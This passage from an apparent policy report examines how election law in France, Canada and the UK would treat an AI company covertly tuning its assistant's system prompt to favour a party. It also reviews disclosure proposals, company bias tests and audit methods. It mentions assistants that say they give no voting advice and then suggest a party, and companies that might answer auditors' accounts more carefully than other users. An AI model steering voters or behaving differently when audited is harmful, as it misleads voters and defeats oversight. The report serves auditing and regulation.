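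In a 1996 case about municipal elections in Annemasse, the Conseil d'État held that rejection is not automatic and that the commission should consider the amount of a gift and the circumstances in which the candidate received it. A small advantage that a candidate could easily have missed is therefore unlikely to lead to rejection.

In France, a supplier can legally give a candidate a discount if the candidate can prove that it is normal commercial practice, such as when every candidate in the race is offered the same terms. An AI company could therefore offer all French candidates the same discount on a chatbot, much as Google offered every US campaign the same way to bypass Gmail's spam filter.

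French law is also unusually strict about sponsored answers. Article L52-1 bans commercial advertising for election purposes in the six months before the month of an election, and courts have applied it to paid search links. A campaign that bought a mention in ChatGPT's answers during this period would probably break the law even if it paid full price.

All of this depends on someone being able to identify the advantage and record it in a campaign account. Transparency International France's *Financer la démocratie* (2025) lists chatbots and generative AI among the technologies that campaign accounts cannot capture. That seems too pessimistic for a candidate's own chatbot, which the campaign can record from an invoice, but about right for a general-purpose assistant. The pollster Lévy (2026), in *IA et politique*, found that French voters had begun using AI to help them decide in that year's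 municipal elections, and candidates' accounts would not show what the AI told them.

### The same tuning in three countries

Suppose an executive at an American AI company wants Smith's party to win a general election. Two months before the vote, she has an engineer add a sentence to the system prompt of the company's assistant, telling the assistant to recommend the party to undecided voters. The work takes an hour. The assistant then has 10 million conversations about the election, and the party doesn't know about the change.

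| Country | Probable result for the party | Probable result for the company | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No contribution and no election expense | Not advertising, but possibly a partisan activity that it must report | Fairly certain for the party, uncertain for the company |
| United Kingdom | No donation and no campaign spending | Meets the purpose test, and breaks the law if the cost exceeds £700 | Fairly certain for the party and on purpose, very uncertain on cost |
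| France | Candidates' accounts probably survive, but a judge could annul a close result | Probably gives a forbidden advantage | Moderately certain at best, for want of a precedent |

The executive has done something much like instructing canvassers, so the Canadian term "partisan activity" fits naturally. But Elections Canada has not applied the term to an assistant's answers, and Lin thinks the agency needs to issue guidance on chatbots. Canada's ban on foreign third parties might not apply, because it is aimed mainly at outsiders with no real business in the country, and an American company with Canadian subscribers does real business there. The company could probably campaign legally if it registered and stayed under the spending cap.

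In the United Kingdom, the result depends almost entirely on which costs count as campaign spending. The system prompt would be excellent evidence of purpose. A company that isn't based in the country may spend no more than £700 on regulated campaigning. The engineer's hour costs far less than that, but computing for 10 million conversations, at one US cent each, costs far more. Under the code, a campaigner counts staff time spent on the campaign, but counts overheads only if they rise above their normal level. The company would say that its overheads had not risen, in which case the executive has broken no spending rule. The Commission could reply that the cost of producing campaign material includes the computing used to write it, which would mean she has spent roughly a hundred times the limit.

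If the company had a British subsidiary, that subsidiary could register and spend much more. Once registered, it would face a lower cap on spending that promotes a single party without that party's permission.

France has the broadest wording, and article L52-8 does not expressly require the candidate to know about the advantage. The CNCCFP's guide warns candidates that foreign interests may help them without their knowledge. But someone else's spending normally goes into a candidate's account only if she agreed to it, so the commission would have little reason to punish Smith's candidates. The executive is at greater risk, because article L113-1 makes it a crime to pay a campaign expense on a candidate's behalf without her request or express consent, which seems to cover secret help.

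Her best defence would be the freedom of the press. French judges have long let newspapers take sides without treating favourable coverage as a gift, and the company could ask for the same treatment. A judge might answer that the assistant's users, unlike newspaper readers, did not know it had taken a side.

French election judges can also annul a result if an irregularity probably decided it, even if the winner was not to blame. Of the three remedies, only this one would help the losing candidate directly. But she normally has ten days after a National Assembly result to challenge it, and she would first have to find out about the system prompt.

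The party's position would change if it discovered the tuning before the vote. It couldn't return the answers as it would a cheque. If it asked the company to keep going, it would be accepting help that is illegal in Canada and France, and also in Britain if the company is American. Saying nothing would be riskier in France, because judges there can treat silence as tacit agreement. A careful party would write to the company at once asking it to stop, and keep a copy of the letter.

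## Which disclosure and audit rules have been proposed, and what could they show?

Most of the proposed disclosure rules would tell voters that they are talking to an AI, or that a campaign is behind it. Such rules suit chatbots run by campaigns or advocacy groups but would reveal little about ChatGPT or Claude. Detecting an unintended skew would probably require an audit, meaning a structured test of an assistant's answers or of its maker's controls. Testing the answers can show that an assistant favours a candidate, but an auditor needs the company's records to find out why.

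### Labels on AI messages

Stéphane Perrault, Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, made the broadest labelling proposal. Recommendation 1.5 of Elections Canada's *Protecting Against Threats to the Electoral Process* (2024) would require a clear marker on every electoral communication generated or altered by AI, whether or not anyone paid to distribute it. The rule would cover text as well as images, audio and video. It would apply during elections, in the regulated period before them, and in parties' contests to choose candidates and leaders.

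A party's own chatbot would clearly need the marker. An assistant's answers would probably need one too if the company gave them on a party's behalf or tuned the assistant to win votes, because the recommendation extends to anyone "whose purpose is to influence electors". The recommendation would not cover an unintended skew. Even if the tuning were deliberate, the marker would tell ChatGPT's users only that an AI wrote the answer. The recommendation also requires a communication "to the public", and the company could argue that a private reply is not one.

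Perrault's Recommendation 1.7 would give voters more useful information by requiring parties, candidates and registered third parties to show the origin of any electoral communication, paid or unpaid. A Canadian party that ran a chatbot on its own website would then have to say who was behind it. Recommendation 1.6 does apply to general-purpose assistants, but it would only require them to point users to official information about when, where and how to vote.

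In May 2026 Perrault asked a parliamentary committee to add AI markers to Bill C-25, which amended Canada's election law (House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, *Evidence*, 2026). Chris Tenove, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, told the same committee that markers might help but were "not essential at this time" (Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions, *House of Commons Testimony*). He thought they would be hard to enforce, and that the main problem was misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. The bill became law on 18 June. The Government of Canada's summary (2026) lists a ban on deceptive deepfakes but no AI marker.

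Tenove also wanted AI services to report all political advertising spending, which would help expose a paid arrangement with a campaign. He called for new transparency mechanisms for inaccurate or manipulated answers, comparable to political ad registries, but did not specify how they would work.

### Naming the sponsor and keeping its instructions

In a brief for the Montreal AI institute Mila, Lin proposes adapting Recommendation 1.5 to chatbot conversations. A chatbot that promotes a party or candidate would have to display two notices throughout the conversation, one stating that it is an AI and the other naming its sponsor. Lin wants these notices required all year, since a conversation in March can still affect a vote in October.

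The brief is aimed at chatbots run by parties, candidates and regulated third parties. Lin proposes that the law presume such a bot is partisan, with exceptions for news organisations, academic research and individual voters' non-commercial use. The proposal probably wouldn't cover an AI company that has not registered as a third party, even if the company had secretly tuned its assistant to steer voters.

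Lin argues that existing advertising rules could cover some paid arrangements without new legislation. Elections Canada could treat a payment to put a chatbot on somebody else's website, or to reach users conversation by conversation, as a placement cost. He also compares the computing cost of each conversation to the price of placing an advertisement. That comparison is weaker, because a party pays for computing to produce the words, much as it pays a printer for each leaflet, whereas a placement cost buys access to an audience.

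Lin's most useful proposal for investigators would require sponsors to keep a written "instruction set" for their chatbots during regulated periods. It would state what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and when the chatbot should pass a conversation to someone else. Elections Canada or the elections commissioner could ask to see it. If a chatbot told voters that Jones planned to abolish pensions, the record would help show whether the sponsor had authorised the claim.

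A written description of a system prompt may differ from the prompt the model received, and models do not always follow their prompts. Investigators would learn more from dated copies of the prompt and a sample of conversations. Lin's proposals remain recommendations to Elections Canada and Parliament.

A voluntary code for political parties from IVADO (2026), a Montreal AI research consortium, covers personal data instead. Parties that sign it agree to get people's consent before using their information to send them AI-targeted messages.

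### What companies test and promise

AI companies already test their models for political bias and publish some of the results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that gives Claude prompts from across the political spectrum and checks whether it engages with them equally well. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the prompts so that others can repeat the test.

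In November 2025 Anthropic also tested competitors' models alongside its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). These scores depend partly on the grader, which was a Claude model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked.

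OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, including stating political opinions as the assistant's own and covering only one side. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

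OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Neither company's test would reliably catch an assistant that favours Smith, because both concentrate on political issues rather than candidates. OpenAI also left out web search, which can easily bring uneven coverage of candidates into an answer. A model could do well on both tests and still write twice as much about an incumbent as about her challenger.

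The companies' election policies cover some of the other cases. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, bans political advertisements in ChatGPT for the current election cycle, which rules out openly selling a mention of Smith. It also forbids customers from using OpenAI's products for large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, which would probably rule out another Dean.Bot.

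Other companies had promised less by June, when *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their policies. Google's election statement did not discuss bias, Meta's did not mention safeguards for Meta AI, and xAI had no clear election policy.

### Making policies and audits compulsory

Erikson proposes that governments require AI companies to have policies on elections and voting advice, including measures against bias. Independent auditors could then check the policies, the safeguards and the advice. Checking the advice matters because a policy can be misleading. Erikson notes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice, then suggest a party or candidate anyway.

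Her proposal would cover unintended skew, which the labelling rules miss. It could also detect the effects of deliberate tuning or a secret arrangement, though not necessarily the reason for them. It would add little for a campaign's own chatbot, since people expect it to favour the campaign's candidate.

Erikson suggests that a politically independent agency could oversee the audits, but notes that countries such as Canada do not have a suitable one. Until they do, governments or AI companies could give universities and civil-society groups the money and data to do the work. Governments could also make companies hire outside auditors, as EU law already does for the largest online services. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, so it would be sensible to give someone outside the company some control over the choice.

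She expects few voters to read the results, but she thinks journalists would report them, as they did with the Dutch tests. She also thinks companies would improve their assistants to keep users and avoid stricter regulation.

No government appears to have adopted her plan for voting advice. California came close to requiring independent audits of AI models more generally, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

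### How to test for favouritism

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Polistemics* that there is no standard audit. One useful method is to swap the candidates' names. The auditor gives an assistant two short platforms, labels one Smith and the other Jones, and asks which candidate would suit a particular voter, then swaps the labels and asks again in a new conversation. If the assistant recommends the same platform both times, it is responding to the policies, but if it recommends Smith both times, the name is affecting its answer.

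Peters and colleagues ran a similar test on German and Dutch parties. They gave three models passages about each party's positions, and in some runs replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A". They also removed the evidence, made it vague or added a contradictory passage. In the German tests, the models scored 97% on average with clear evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. The failures varied with the party labels, which suggests that the models were filling gaps in the evidence with existing associations with each party.

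However, name swaps miss any skew caused by uneven coverage of the candidates, because the auditor gives the assistant equal information about both. To detect that skew, the auditor has to let the assistant find its own information.

Testing an assistant with voter profiles comes closer to real use. The Dutch data protection authority invented its profiles, but Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They told Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to that person, then asked it to recommend a party.

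They compared Gemini's advice with a simple formula, which measures how far a voter is from a party on each issue and multiplies the distance by the issue's importance:

mismatch = Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

Suppose a voter puts herself at 8 on an 11-point immigration scale and gives the issue an importance of 5. A party that experts place at 10 is 2 points away from her, so its mismatch on immigration is 5 × 2 = 10. The party with the lowest total mismatch across all three issues is her best match.

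Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Despite this skew, Gemini chose a party closer to the voter's views on these issues than the one they had voted for in a slim majority of cases.

The auditor has to ask each question more than once, because answers vary. She should also record the exact model and dates, and vary which candidate she names first. If other models grade the answers, several graders are better than one. Peters and colleagues used three, from different model families than the models they were testing, and accepted the majority grade.

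### When 560 answers out of 1,000 favour one candidate

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant 1,000 questions about a race between candidates A and B, each in a new conversation, and 560 answers favour A. If the assistant favoured neither candidate, about 500 answers would favour A, but the exact number would vary by chance, like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For independent answers and an even split, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

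The result is six points above 50%, or about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in fewer than one in 5,000 such audits.

This calculation works only if the answers are independent. Suppose the auditor wrote just 50 questions and asked each one 20 times. If the assistant answers a question much the same way every time, the repeats add little information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times she asks each question and ρ measures how similar the repeated answers are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if they are always the same.

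| Similarity of repeats (ρ) | Effective number of answers | Standard error | Distance of 56% from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.8 standard errors |
| 0.1 | 345 | 2.7 points | 2.2 standard errors |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5.1 points | 1.2 standard errors |
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 0.8 standard errors |

At a similarity of 0.5, the auditor's 1,000 answers give only as much information as about 95 independent ones, so the lead for A could easily be due to chance. The repeats still give her a good estimate of how the assistant answers those 50 questions. To learn how it treats voters in general, she needs more questions, worded in more ways.

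Testing many races also produces false positives. If she checked all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and treated every gap larger than two standard errors as favouritism, she would flag about 20 races even if the assistant favoured no candidate.

### Choosing what counts as fair

Comparing the result with an even split makes sense only if a fair assistant would recommend A and B equally often. Suppose the 1,000 questions come from voter profiles, and 580 of those voters agree more with A. A fair assistant would recommend A about 580 times, so 560 recommendations are no evidence that it favours her. If only 450 voters agreed more with A, 560 would be about 110 more than expected, rather than the 60 suggested by an even split.

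The total number of recommendations for each candidate can also obscure bad advice. If 500 voter profiles fit candidate A and 500 fit candidate B, an assistant could recommend A 560 times by advising all of A's profiles correctly and 60 of B's wrongly. It could also reach 560 by wrongly advising 70 of A's profiles and 130 of B's, which makes 200 errors instead of 60. An auditor should therefore report how often the profiles that fit each candidate get the right recommendation, as well as each candidate's overall share of recommendations.

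A formula like Atkinson and Saproza's is a better baseline than an even split, but theirs covers only three issues and uses experts' 2024 estimates of party positions. It does not account for whether a voter distrusts a party's leader or cares most about pensions. A different formula might have produced a figure other than 1.5.

Choosing a standard is harder when a user asks about the candidates without giving any views. An auditor could expect equal space for everyone, or space in proportion to support in the polls. Brazilian assistants that nearly always named Lula first look strongly biased by the first standard but much less so by the second, since Lula led many polls. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

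*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence opinions, so that no one has to decide which opinion is correct. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue, and researchers measure how their opinions change. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to AI models, most of them about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. On average, the conversations about policy tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. This is a promising way to judge advice about policies, but it would be harder to apply to advice about candidates, because few of them will ever be the subject of a deliberative poll.

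The choice of questions and baseline can change an audit's conclusion, so an auditor should fix both before she sees any answers. She could deposit them with a third party and publish them only after the test, so that she can't adjust them to suit the results and the company can't prepare for them.

### What the answers cannot show

Even a perfect test of the answers would not show why 560 of them favoured A, so in a US campaign-finance case it would not settle whether the company had an electoral purpose.

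The test may also miss what individual voters see. Auditors usually start with a new account that has no history, while an assistant may have a record from earlier conversations that a user is a nurse worried about rent. Auditors can create accounts with different histories, but they cannot reproduce the histories of millions of users.

Her results also go out of date if the company changes its model or instructions. An audit from August would then be a poor guide to the answers voters got in October. Repeating the test daily would reveal sudden changes, but a company that recognised the auditor's accounts could give them more careful answers than it gives other users.

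### What access to the company would add

The easiest records to check are the assistant's hidden instructions, called the system prompt. An auditor could search every version for the names of candidates and parties, and find out who made each change and when. An instruction to favour a candidate would be strong evidence of deliberate tuning. Finding no such instruction would prove less, because the company could have steered the model through training instead.

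Training records are harder to interpret. They include the example answers, the guidelines for people who rate answers, and the qualities the company rewards. The auditor could check whether any of these mentioned candidates, and whether the company's own tests had found a skew. But she still might not be able to explain a particular recommendation. Atkinson and Saproza think the effect of developers' values on a model's party recommendations is "all but impossible to trace".

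Logs of real conversations would show how often voters ask for advice and whether personalised answers favour anyone. They are also the most private records, since users may reveal their politics, health and family problems in the same conversation. Removing names isn't always enough to hide who a user is. For instance, Mia Taylor gave Claude a photo of her ballot, and a ballot can narrow down where someone lives.

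A safer method is for the company to run the auditor's test on its own logs and give her only the totals. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic shows that a company can do this kind of analysis, but outsiders could not check the sample or grading. An independent auditor should at least choose the sample and grading method, and inspect a few conversations under strict rules.

Companies will also object that rivals could copy their instructions and training methods. That concern is reasonable for a full description of how a model was trained, but it is a weak reason to hide one sentence about a Senate candidate. An auditor bound by confidentiality could publish that sentence and keep the rest secret. The public would then have to trust the auditor's account of what was left out, so the auditor's independence from the company would matter even more.

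Caroline Simard, Canada's elections commissioner, asked the committee considering Bill C-25 to make parties and candidates keep documents for a fixed period, because investigators might otherwise struggle to get evidence. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) lists changes that let her demand documents without first going to court, but it does not list a duty to keep them. A similar rule could require AI companies to keep dated copies of their system prompts and bias tests until the deadline for bringing a case had passed. This would cost the companies little, and nobody outside them would see the records unless an investigator asked for them.
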